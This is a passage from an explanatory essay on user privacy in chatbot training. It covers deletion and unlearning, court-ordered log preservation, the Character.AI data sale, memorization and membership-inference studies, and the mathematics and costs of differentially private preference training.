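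Regulators have achieved more through pressure than through fines. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI introduced a way to opt out of training. In 2024 the Irish regulator got Meta to pause its plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object, de-identification and output filters. The Irish regulator also took X to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

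Meta did win one court ruling on the substance. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction against the training and accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis. The ruling came in a summary proceeding and concerned public posts, so it gives little support to training on a private conversation about lithium, where expectations are quite different.

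### What deletion reaches

Suppose Dana regrets the conversation and deletes it. Removing the chat from the log is the easy part, and normally happens within about 30 days.

The next place to look is the training data. If Dana's preference record still carries her account number, the company can find it and leave it out of the next training run. De-identifying the record by removing that link lowers the risk that someone recognizes her, but it also makes her right to deletion harder to carry out, because the company may no longer know which record is hers.

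A user's influence is hardest to remove from the weights, as a model with a single adjustable number shows. Let g be the gap between the scores of answers B and A, starting at zero. With a step size of 1, each vote for B adds σ(−g) to g. Dana's vote raises g from 0 to 0.50. The next user also picks B, which adds only 0.38 because the model already favors B, and g reaches 0.88. If the company then subtracts Dana's 0.50, g falls to 0.38. But if she had never voted, the second vote would have added 0.50, and g would be 0.50. Her vote changed the step that followed it, and in a real model it slightly changes every later step across billions of weights.

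The dependable remedy is to restore a copy of the model saved before her record was added and retrain it without that record. This takes far less computation for preference training than for pre-training, but a service with hundreds of millions of users receives deletion requests constantly. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed dividing the data among separate models and combining their answers. With twenty models, a deletion requires retraining only one, which is about a twentieth of the work. But each model learns from less data, and running twenty large language models to answer one question is hardly practical.

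Other methods adjust the finished model, for instance by training it to predict the unwanted text badly. In *MUSE*, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most reduced verbatim recall, but only one avoided serious leaks about what had been in the training data. The methods often made the model worse in general, and they worked poorly when deletion requests came one after another. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some of the supposedly forgotten material was only hidden. Models treated with methods meant to preserve their usefulness retained on average 21% of what they were supposed to forget, and 83% after the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory.

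These experiments involved facts and passages that a tester can ask for. A single preference record may leave much less behind, perhaps only a slight tendency to explain blood tests. In that case there is little to remove, and Dana has little reason to mind. But neither she nor the company can easily tell how much the record left behind.

This also weakens the right to object. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right "largely theoretical" once the data are in a trained model. Since 2025, California's law has specified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. Residents can therefore argue that deletion should extend to the model, but the law doesn't give companies a method for doing this. For now, being able to choose before training protects people better than any right they can use afterwards.

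### When a court forbids deletion

A company may also have to keep chats that its users have deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and argued that ChatGPT's logs might contain evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats from ordinary consumer accounts, including deleted and temporary ones, and much of OpenAI's business with developers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

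If Dana had deleted her lithium chat that June, OpenAI would still have kept it, because a court order required it to preserve deleted chats. She was not a party to the case, and the judge turned down individual users who tried to intervene. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but the district judge upheld it.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and the company returned to its normal deletion schedule, but it still had to keep the data it had already preserved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and the district judge affirmed that order in January 2026.

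Courts had reason to require OpenAI to preserve chats, since a defendant could otherwise let evidence disappear, and removing names gave users some protection. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used the preserved chats for training. But the case shows that courts can prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete chats, so users are safer if the company never stores them.

### Children's chats

Children can't give legal consent in the way adults can. In the United States, online services need a parent's verifiable consent before they knowingly collect personal information from a child under 13. In the EU, the age at which young people can consent for themselves to online services varies by country from 13 to 16. American federal law treats older teenagers much like adults, although California requires an opt-in before a company sells the data of anyone it knows to be under 16.

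In 2025, King and colleagues found that companies handled teenagers' chats differently. Anthropic did not accept users under 18 but did not verify ages at sign-up. Microsoft accepted teenagers but excluded them from training when they were logged in. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI let teenagers open accounts and described no separate treatment, so King and colleagues inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. Microsoft's practice suggests that companies can exclude teenagers from training, at least those who give their real age.

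In 2022 the FTC required WW, formerly called Weight Watchers, to delete data that its diet app for children had collected without proper parental consent. WW also had to delete any algorithms derived from that data.

### The sale of Character.AI

Users give consent to a particular company, which can later be sold. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Its models, training datasets and users' conversations all went up for sale or license, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

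Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general gave notice within two days that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. In November, 42 of them asked the court to reject the planned auction. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarizes their account of the data. The company held chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and the files included risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some people, including minors, had confided in characters posing as therapists and physicians.

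The attorneys general pointed out that the company had promised users in its privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information". The chatbots had also promised privacy. Jones recounts that when consumer groups tested a therapist character, it told them that everything they shared "stays just between you and me". A child might well have believed that promise, though no user could have enforced it. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), the first proposed deal, for $10 million, put no privacy limits on the buyer, a company formed a day before its bid.

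American bankruptcy law gives some weight to a company's promise not to sell personal data. If a company's policy forbids passing on the data, a sale must either comply with the policy or win the court's approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed. But the court must also consider creditors, and the data may be among the most valuable assets available to them. Privacy policies also commonly reserve a right to transfer data in a merger or bankruptcy, so a promise not to sell can protect users less than they expect.

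In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. User data will go to the buyer, but the company says it will exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. For minors, this is a large improvement on the first deal. However, the company has to know which users are minors, and the data of a child who signed up with a false birth date may be transferred along with the adults' data. Adults relied on the same policy, and their chats are moving to a company they did not choose.

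Jones had asked the court to pause the sale of both the data and the models until it knew how the company had built them. If Character.AI trained its models on minors' conversations, keeping those conversations out of the sale will not remove what the models learned from them.

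## What a trained model can reveal, and what differential privacy promises

Whoever takes over Character.AI's models may acquire some of what users typed even without the chats, depending on what someone can recover from a trained model. Researchers use three terms for this:

- Memorization: a model can reproduce a near copy of text it was trained on.
- Extraction: someone gets training text out of a model, possibly without having known it before.
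- Membership inference: someone who already has a piece of text tests whether developers used it for training.

A model has memorized Dana's question about lithium if it can complete her opening words with the rest of her message. Extraction is when a stranger gets the model to do this. Membership inference tests whether her message was in the training data. The person running the test already has her words, but the result can still disclose something about her. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital's clinical model trained only on patients with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that Dana's record was in that model's training data also learns her diagnosis.

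### Memorization at each stage of RLHF

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) traced training data through each stage of RLHF at Google. They mainly used Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion weights, and had a larger model write 6,554 Python programs. They gave 1,489 of these programs invented file paths that looked personal, such as a folder under someone's full name.

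To test for memorization, the researchers gave the trained model the start of a program and compared its continuation with the original. They counted the program as memorized if the two differed by at most a tenth of their characters and the continuation from a control model that had not been trained on the program was less close to the original. They needed the control because code is predictable. Any competent model will close an open bracket, for example. "Memorized" here means that the model can regenerate the text, so OpenAI's statement that its models keep no copies of their training data doesn't rule out memorization.

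| How the programs entered training | Ordinary programs memorized | Planted file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning on the text | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training the reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Under 0.5% | Not reported separately |
| Direct preference learning | 18.2% to 19.5% | 0.6% |

The last row refers to identity preference optimization, a method related to DPO that directly changes the probability of the recorded words. In RLHF, the reward model provides only a score for each response, which carries little information about how any training record was worded.

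Pappu and colleagues conclude that companies might be able to use sensitive data in reward models at low risk. The figures support this for verbatim copying, with some reservations. They tested direct preference learning on different models, Gemma 2B and 7B, which may explain part of the gap. There was hardly any gap for the planted paths. They also checked only the model's single most likely continuation, whereas a persistent stranger could sample thousands.

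Text that a model memorized before RLHF can also remain memorized afterwards. Of 319 programs that one model had memorized during fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% remained memorized after reinforcement learning. The share of planted paths it reproduced depended on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a strong penalty, the model reproduced 54.8% of them, the same share as before RLHF, and with the weakest it reproduced 12.6%. If a company fine-tunes on Dana's chat directly and then applies RLHF, the low figures for reward models don't apply to her.

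### Membership inference on preference records

DPO is also more vulnerable than RLHF to membership inference. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) measured this with AUROC, the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than a randomly chosen record from outside the training set. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1. Their test compares the trained model with a reference model to see how far training has favored the chosen answer over the rejected one.

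The researchers trained Mistral-7B on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, using readers' votes as preferences. After DPO, the test reached an AUROC of 0.80 from the chosen answer alone and 0.93 from the whole record. Older tests, which look only at single answers, would have understated this leak. After RLHF, the test reached 0.52, close to guessing.

The type of preference mattered too. On film reviews, where the preferred text was the more positive one, the AUROC after DPO was only 0.56. Mistral-7B could tell the preferred reviews from the others over 90% of the time after one pass through a fifth of the data, so it didn't need to learn much from individual records. Dana's preference for an answer that explains blood tests is probably closer to the Stack Exchange case, since no simple rule like that predicts it.

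This test would be hard for an outsider to run on a commercial chatbot. It requires the probabilities the model assigns to its answers and a reference model, although a model of a different size from the same family worked nearly as well (0.86 to 0.88 on Stack Exchange). The tester also needs Dana's prompt, both answers and her choice, which normally only she and the company have. The result is more useful as a warning that DPO leaves a detectable trace of individual records. An average like AUROC can also hide a few people whose records are easy to identify, and Brown and colleagues point out that such tests are good at finding unusual records, which are often the sensitive ones.

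### Extraction from open models

To test whether post-training data can be extracted from a model, researchers need one whose developers have published that data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) generated a million outputs from the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, then searched 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each output.

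Character-by-character comparison of a smaller sample found almost no matches, while comparison by meaning found at least ten times as many. In one typical match, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. A smaller model trained on the outputs did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, though it was clearly worse at following precise instructions.

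Barbero and colleagues also recovered exact training questions from a model trained by reinforcement learning. That surprised them, because this kind of training rewards good answers and does not directly make the model more likely to generate the questions. Yet the probability of generating some questions had risen from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000, and they could not explain why.

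This result can't be compared directly with the rate of under 0.5% that Pappu and colleagues found for reinforcement-learning prompts, although the two seem to conflict and Jamie Hayes and Ilia Shumailov worked on both studies. The earlier study counted near-exact continuations of particular prompts, while the later one searched for any output that resembled the training data and gave no comparable rate for reinforcement learning. Neither measure is quite right for privacy. A character comparison would miss a paraphrase that kept "nurse", "small town" and "lithium" and could expose Dana. A near copy would still count as a match in meaning if the job and drug were changed so that it exposed nobody.

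The data in these experiments were mostly mathematics problems and instructions, not private chats. OLMo 2 was also trained with DPO on 378,000 preference pairs, but the extraction experiment covered only the fine-tuning examples. The method also depends on control over formatting that users of closed models don't have. Barbero and colleagues think an attack on a closed model would be harder but not necessarily impossible. So developers have good reason to expect some post-training data to leak, but nobody has shown that a stranger can extract a real user's preference record from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

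It is also unclear whether a rare record like Dana's is at more or less risk than a common one. OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce examples that appeared often or resembled earlier training data. But Brown and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, regard atypical text as especially prone to memorization.

### Training on examples of discretion

An easy remedy would be to add preference records that train the model not to disclose private information. Yang, Liu and Li (2026) tried this with DPO in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*. They started with 1,000 ordinary preference pairs, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and added invented pairs in which the rejected answer disclosed a made-up identifier and the preferred answer did not.

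On Gemma 2 2B, membership inference reached an AUROC of 0.804 after ordinary DPO and between 0.596 and 0.629 with the added examples. That looks like a large improvement, but the results by type of record are much less encouraging:

| Added privacy examples | All records | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Privacy examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.795 | – |
| 269 | 0.608 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.469 |
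| 538 | 0.629 | 0.767 | 0.737 | 0.539 |
| 1,076 | 0.596 | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.493 |

The ordinary records were as easy to detect as before, even with the most privacy examples. The overall score still fell, probably because the mixed test now included invented records that the attack could not detect. A company that reported only the overall score would overstate how well it protected its users.

The smallest addition lowered the scores for ordinary records, but the experiment can't show why. Every version trained for only 100 steps regardless of dataset size, so adding privacy examples also changed how often the model trained on the ordinary ones. The results are also uncertain because Yang and colleagues trained each version only three times and tested each type of record on just 17 to 55 training records per run.

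Yang and colleagues also found that the models trained on privacy examples were less likely to produce the invented identifiers. This shows that training a model to withhold certain strings makes it less likely to produce those strings, which would not include Dana's details. It can't show that the added examples reduced memorization of the identifiers, because the ordinary model had never seen them. They acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee and that they haven't shown it resists extraction.

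### The definition of differential privacy

All the evidence so far comes from particular attacks, and a better attack may succeed where these failed. Differential privacy limits how much any one contribution can affect training, so its protection doesn't depend on the attacker's method.

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are the same except that only D contains Dana's record. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and every set S of possible trained models,

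P( M(D) is in S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) is in S ) + δ

For example, S could be the set of models that would reveal to a stranger that a nurse was starting lithium. Suppose training without Dana's record produces such a model 1% of the time. With ε at 1 and δ at zero, adding her record can raise that to at most about 2.7%, because e^ε is then about 2.7.

The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise a company with a million records could pick one at random, publish it in full and still satisfy the definition with a δ of one in a million.

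### What ε means for an observer

Suppose someone who has the trained model wants to know whether Dana's record was in the training data. Take δ as zero. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the odds they started with by the ratio of two probabilities, that of getting this model with her record and that of getting it without. Differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε, so

odds afterwards ≤ e^ε · odds beforehand

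An observer who starts at even odds can therefore reach a certainty of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry model, applied to ε.

| Privacy budget | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| ε = 2 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
| ε = 8 | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

The observer remains in real doubt at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 the guarantee allows them to become nearly certain that someone was in the data, even if that seemed unlikely beforehand. The blogger Ted works through the same calculation in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* and says larger values get "scary quite fast".

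These worst-case limits hold even if the observer knows every other record in the dataset and training happens to produce the most revealing model possible. Actual leakage is usually lower, so ε = 8 may still stop many real attacks, but the evidence for that comes from experiments rather than the formula.

The guarantee also holds against people with outside knowledge. In *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) state precisely what such an observer can infer and prove that the protection extends to the version with δ. This matters for Dana because her employer already knows she is a nurse in a small town. Removing names and account numbers gives no comparable assurance, because whether it works depends on what the reader already knows.

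But differential privacy limits only the difference that Dana's own data makes. It doesn't stop anyone from learning general facts and applying them to her. A model may learn from thousands of chats that people who ask about starting lithium often have bipolar disorder. Someone who knows that Dana takes lithium can then guess her diagnosis, and could have done so even if she had never used the service.

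### Repeated training and later processing

When a company uses the same data for two releases, the privacy losses add up, a property called composition. If each release has a privacy budget of ε and uses separate randomness, the probability of any given pair of results can change by a factor of at most e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε), so the combined budget is 2ε.

Suppose a company keeps Dana's record for years and uses it to train eight successive models, each with ε = 1. By this simple rule, someone who has all eight could go from even odds to 99.97% certainty, though each model alone would have allowed only 73%. More careful accounting gives a smaller total for many releases, but the total still grows. A budget quoted for one model therefore means little unless the company also discloses how often it reuses the data. Deleting the record limits the total, because the company can't train the next model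 on a record it no longer has.

Post-processing helps the company because once a result is differentially private, further computation can't weaken the guarantee unless it goes back to the protected data. Every unwanted chatbot comes from some set of reward models, and the definition already limits how much Dana's record can change the probability that training produces a reward model in that set.

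Cho and Sun build their method on this. They apply differential privacy only when training the reward model and treat the training of the language model as post-processing, so the later stage uses no further privacy budget. This holds only if the later stage doesn't use the private records. Reinforcement learning needs prompts, and if a developer reused Dana's message as one, the reward model's guarantee would not cover that use. The extraction results for reinforcement learning suggest that such reuse isn't a purely technical worry.

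### The unit of protection

The definition compares datasets that differ by one unit, so a guarantee can't be interpreted until the company specifies the unit. Suppose Dana contributed 50 preference records over a year, and the company reports a budget of ε = 1.

| Unit | What differs between the two datasets | What Dana gets |
|---|---|---|
| Label | One of her choices between two answers | Protection for each choice, but none for her prompts |
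| Record | One prompt, its two answers and her choice | Protection for each record, but very little for the 50 together |
| User | Everything she contributed | The full guarantee for all 50 records |

Label-level privacy suits paid annotators. Developers can provide it with randomized response, which flips some labels at random. Cho and Sun note that much of the research on private preference training protects only labels, which would leave Dana's prompts exposed.

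Record-level privacy covers Dana's message about lithium as long as the secret appears in only one record. But someone managing an illness will mention it repeatedly. If each of k records has a budget of ε, the simplest calculation gives them together a budget of kε. For Dana that is 50, and e^50 is a 22-digit number, too large to be a useful limit. To guarantee her ε = 1 overall in this way, the company would have to train with ε = 0.02 per record, and her δ would still be about 85 times the single-record δ.

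*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that record-level privacy protects the heaviest contributors least. In its training set of emails from the energy company Enron, half of the senders had written at most two messages, while one had written 5,049. Tighter privacy calculations exist for DP-SGD, the standard private training method, but a developer who relies on record-level training still has to cap the number of records per person.

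User-level privacy avoids this inequality by treating everything from one person as a single unit. It comes closest to what people would probably understand a promise about "your data" to mean. In practice, a company can only count accounts, so someone with one account at home and another on a phone may get two separate privacy budgets.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what the trained model reveals, and a company can satisfy it while its staff read every chat. Chua and colleagues explicitly allow the trainer to inspect all user data when choosing which records to use. Some versions add noise before the data leave the user's device, but standard differentially private training starts with an ordinary log of the chats. Hackers, courts and the buyer of a bankrupt company can get that log, however carefully the developers trained the model.

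Differential privacy also doesn't settle how long the company may keep the log or what it may use the log for. The mathematics is the same whether the company trains the model for accurate medical answers or to be a more likable chatbot. A private model also doesn't stop the company from using her original chat to choose ads for her.

A company's claim to use differential privacy is therefore hard to evaluate on its own. At a minimum, a user would need to know ε, δ, the unit of protection and how many releases the budget covers. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone. The agency published Near, Darais and Lefkovitz's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help organizations assess such claims.

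### Secrets that several people know

Brown and colleagues raise the more basic objection that differential privacy protects units of data, such as a record or an account, but a secret in ordinary language rarely stays inside one unit. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob then discusses it with Charlie. If a developer removed everything Alice wrote, the divorce would still be in the dataset. User-level privacy only makes training behave almost as if Alice's messages were missing, so it can't hide the divorce either.

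The guarantee also weakens as more people mention the same secret. Suppose Dana, her brother and their mother each tell a chatbot about the brother's breakdown, and the company trains with user-level privacy at ε = 1. Their combined ε is 3, which would let an observer go from even odds to 95% confidence. Some secrets are shared by far more people. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing anything. If a company had trained a model on all their messages at the same ε, the combined guarantee would have offered no meaningful protection.

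Training data can contain information about people who contributed none of it. Brown and colleagues found an Enron employee who had emailed his wife's Social Security number to a colleague. The wife had no account for a user-level guarantee to cover, so her protection depended on how many other people had written the number down.

They conclude that developers should train general language models only on text that people meant for the public, but could adapt a model to one person's private writing if only that person uses the adapted model. Under this rule, Dana's record could improve her own chatbot but nobody else's.

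Defenders of differential privacy can reply that chatbot logs fit the definition better than emails do. Brown and colleagues name a personal search history as a case where user-level privacy works well, and Dana's questions about lithium resemble one because nobody else is likely to have typed the same facts about her. This argument is weaker for her brother's breakdown and for text that people paste in from others. It also weakens as chatbots gain access to inboxes, because a message between Dana and her brother could then enter the dataset through both accounts.

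A developer could also choose a larger unit to protect, such as a family or a company. That would cover secrets within the group, but the developer would need to know who belongs to it, and larger units make useful training harder. Whatever the unit, the guarantee must weaken as more people share the same information, because a model that could learn nothing from what many people say couldn't learn that patients want to hear about side effects. Differential privacy can't distinguish that kind of common knowledge from a secret that 300 people share.

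*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses part of the problem by randomizing the characters of a prompt, so nobody has to decide beforehand which words are private. In tests on emails and clinical notes, language models recovered sensitive identifiers about as rarely as they recovered random words, but they recovered other words much more often. This would help protect a Social Security number wherever it appears, but it would probably help less with Dana's illness, because a model could guess "lithium" from nearby mentions of blood tests and a psychiatrist.

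Brown and colleagues doubt that consent can fill the gap. They argue that even experts only partly understand how much a model may reveal, and that no one person has the right to give away a secret that belongs to several people. User-level privacy helps with the problem of unknown risk, because a company could tell Dana the most that anyone could learn from her taking part. If the privacy budget was small and somebody explained it to her properly, she could decide on that basis, but she would still have no authority to decide for her brother.

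Their argument counts more against calling a model "privacy-preserving" than against using differential privacy. They acknowledge that training a model with differential privacy is better for an individual user than training the same model without it, but they worry that companies will treat the guarantee as permission to collect new kinds of private text.

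## The cost of protecting whole preference records

The definition of differential privacy sets a condition on training but doesn't specify how to meet it. To protect whole preference records, developers nearly always use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). DP-SGD usually makes the trained model worse and the training slower. The size of both effects depends a great deal on how many of the model's weights the developer trains.

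### How DP-SGD works

In ordinary training, a program draws a batch of records and computes a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss on that record. The program averages the gradients and uses the result to adjust the weights slightly. There is no limit on how much one unusual record can shift the average.

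DP-SGD adds such a limit and then hides what remains of each record's pull:

1. Draw a random batch, in which every record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. Compute each record's gradient separately.
3. Clip the gradients. If one is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every number in the sum. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation z·C, where z is called the noise multiplier.
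5. Divide by the batch size B and take the step.

In symbols, with gᵢ for the gradient of record i,

new weights = old weights − (step size / B) · ( Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise ), where clip(g) = g · min(1, C / length of g)

Suppose a model has two weights, a batch has two records, and C and z are both 1. Dana's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The other record's gradient, (0.3, −0.4), has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Their sum is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise is (−0.7, 1.1), the noisy sum is (0.2, 1.5) and the average is (0.1, 0.75). Without clipping or noise, the average would have been (1.65, 1.8). Clipping cut Dana's gradient to a fifth of its length, and the noise changed the direction of the step. In return, removing her record can shift the sum by at most 1, whatever she typed, and noise of that size makes such a shift hard to detect.

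Finally, accounting converts the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of training steps into a total ε. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on 179,000 preference records in batches of 4,096, so each record had about a 2.3% chance of being in a given batch. If a step has ε = 1 for a record that is certain to be in the batch, random sampling lowers that ε to ln(1 + 0.023 × (e − 1)), or about 0.039, because an observer doesn't know whether the record was drawn.

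Their 50 passes over the data took roughly 2,200 steps. Adding the losses from each step would give a total ε of about 85. A sharper theorem, which accounts for how losses from independent noise partly cancel, gives about 12 with δ at one in 100,000. Accounting tailored to the noise in DP-SGD usually gives an even smaller total. Developers often choose ε first and use software to find the noise multiplier, as Cho and Sun did with Opacus, a standard library.

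### Why the number of trained weights matters

Clipping limits the length of a record's whole gradient to C, no matter how many weights it covers. But noise is added to each weight separately, so its total length over d weights is about z·C·√d. Training four times as many weights therefore doubles the total noise without raising the limit on the useful signal.

In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran DP-SGD as a baseline for their own method, which protects only the preference label. They used a noise multiplier of 0.37, a clipping limit of 1 and batches of 64. The table applies these settings to three cases. In each, the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1.

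| What the developer trains | Weights | Length of the noise after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| A linear reward head on a frozen model | 2,049 | 0.26 |
| Small adapters in one block of the model | 102,400 | 1.9 |
| All of a 3-billion-weight model | 3 billion | 317 |

These lengths exaggerate the damage somewhat. The noise in any single direction is only about 0.006, and it does harm only where the model's behavior is sensitive to it. If most of the three billion directions hardly matter, much of the noise is harmless. Jiang and colleagues looked for this kind of concentration and found that 20 directions accounted for 89% of the variation in a sample of gradient differences between preferred and rejected answers. But the sample contained only 32 differences, which can't span more than 32 directions, so the result is weak evidence about a model with billions of weights.

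### A private version of the whole pipeline

In 2023, Wu and colleagues became, to their knowledge, the first to align language models with differential privacy. They applied DP-SGD to fine-tuning on example answers, reward model training, and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model.

For a summarization task, they used 100,000 Reddit posts with reference summaries for fine-tuning, 179,000 preference records for the reward model, and 200,000 posts without summaries for PPO. They assumed that each person contributed to only one of these datasets, so the whole pipeline's budget is the ε of a single stage. If Dana had contributed to all three, her budget would be 3ε by the simple rule.

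Protecting only the last stage, PPO, is not enough to protect preference records, even though that stage produces the released model. The noise in PPO hides the effect of one post in the PPO dataset, but a preference record affects the reward model, and through it the score of every answer in every batch. Clipping one post's gradient doesn't limit that influence, and the accounting can't assume that the record is absent from most batches. Once the reward model is itself private, the PPO stage can use it as if it were public. Wu and colleagues left open whether another design could work without a private reward model.

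They also had to simplify PPO. It normally makes several passes over each batch, which complicates the privacy accounting, so they made only one. This did not measurably reduce performance. At ε = 4, the smallest model scored 2.74 with one pass and 2.73 with four.

That test used film reviews and involved no human preferences. GPT-2 models had to continue a review in a positive tone, and a ready-made sentiment classifier scored the result. GPT-2 Large scored 3.20 at ε = 4, while the best model trained without privacy, GPT-2 Medium, scored 3.45. All the models scored slightly below zero before training, so privacy removed only a small part of the improvement. At ε = 1, GPT-2 Large scored only 0.71. Wu and colleagues suspect the settings were poor for ε = 1, because they had tuned them at ε = 4.

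Summarization is the better test because the reward model had to learn from human choices. The table gives the average reward before and after PPO.

| Model | Private, ε = 1 | Private, ε = 4 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.63 → 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.65 → 0.92 | 0.70 → 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 → 0.40 | 0.52 → 1.06 | 0.54 → 1.49 |

At ε = 4, private training raised GPT-2 Large's score from about 0.5 to 1.06, while non-private training raised it to 1.49. Private training therefore achieved 57% of the non-private gain. For the two smaller models, it achieved 20% to 25%. At ε = 1, reinforcement learning made every model worse.

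Several details make these figures hard to generalize. Because computing power was limited, private PPO made one pass through the posts, compared with 100 through the film reviews. GPT-2 Large also scored higher at ε = 2 (1.14) than at ε = 8 (0.93), which suggests that tuning or luck mattered as much as the privacy budget. A reward model trained without privacy, rather than people, scored the results. Wu and colleagues also set δ to one divided by the number of records, which is too large, though they say a smaller δ would raise ε only slightly.

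Larger models generally did better when trained with privacy protection. This is consistent with the argument about noise because Wu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains only small matrices added to it, totaling well under a million numbers even for GPT-2 Large. A larger frozen model is a better starting point for training and adds comparatively little noise.

### DP-SGD on models with billions of weights

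Because GPT-2 was already old in 2023, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) used Llama-8B in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*. They also replaced plain gradient descent with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. With DPO at ε = 3, models trained with their private AdamW averaged 1.88 on a reward model's scale, compared with 1.69 for DP-SGD. They recommend privacy budgets (ε) between 2 and 5.

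There are good reasons to doubt these results. AdamW still led by 1.87 to 1.65 without any privacy, so its advantage seems to have little to do with privacy. The model trained at ε = 3 scored slightly higher than the one trained with no privacy, while the one at ε = 1 scored lower than the one at ε = 0, which by definition could learn nothing from the data. As written, the algorithm clips the gradient of the whole batch instead of each record's. That can still protect a record, but a larger batch no longer dilutes the noise, so near-perfect results on a model with eight billion weights are hard to believe. Chen and colleagues also describe two accounting methods, and by their own analysis one of them doesn't fit the way they sample. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an adaptive optimizer is the better choice for private training, though it may well be.

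Jiang and colleagues got far less encouraging results from their DP-SGD baseline. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with DPO on Anthropic-HH, a public set of 161,000 dialogues, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. Their main measure, reward accuracy, is the share of test pairs in which the trained model favors the preferred reply over the rejected one more than the reference model does.

| Measure | DP-SGD, ε = 16 | Without privacy |
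|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy (chance is 50%) | 55% | 64% |
| DPO loss (0.693 before training) | 0.688 | 0.62 |
| Average gap between the two replies' rewards | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The private model picked the better reply barely more often than chance, and its privacy guarantee was very weak. At ε = 16, an observer's odds that a particular person was in the data could rise by a factor of nearly nine million.

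Jiang and colleagues were arguing for another method and didn't tune the baseline much. They tried clipping limits from 0.1 to 100 without clear improvement, but otherwise kept settings from ordinary DPO. Private training usually benefits from much larger batches. With batches of 4,096, as in Wu and colleagues' reward model, the noise in each step would have been 64 times smaller. But one pass over this dataset would then have given only about 40 steps, so they would have needed many more passes, each using more of the privacy budget and more computing time.

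### Memory and computing time

DP-SGD already took six times as long as ordinary DPO in that experiment. A graphics processor (GPU) is efficient because it handles many records together, and computing a separate gradient for each record loses part of that benefit.

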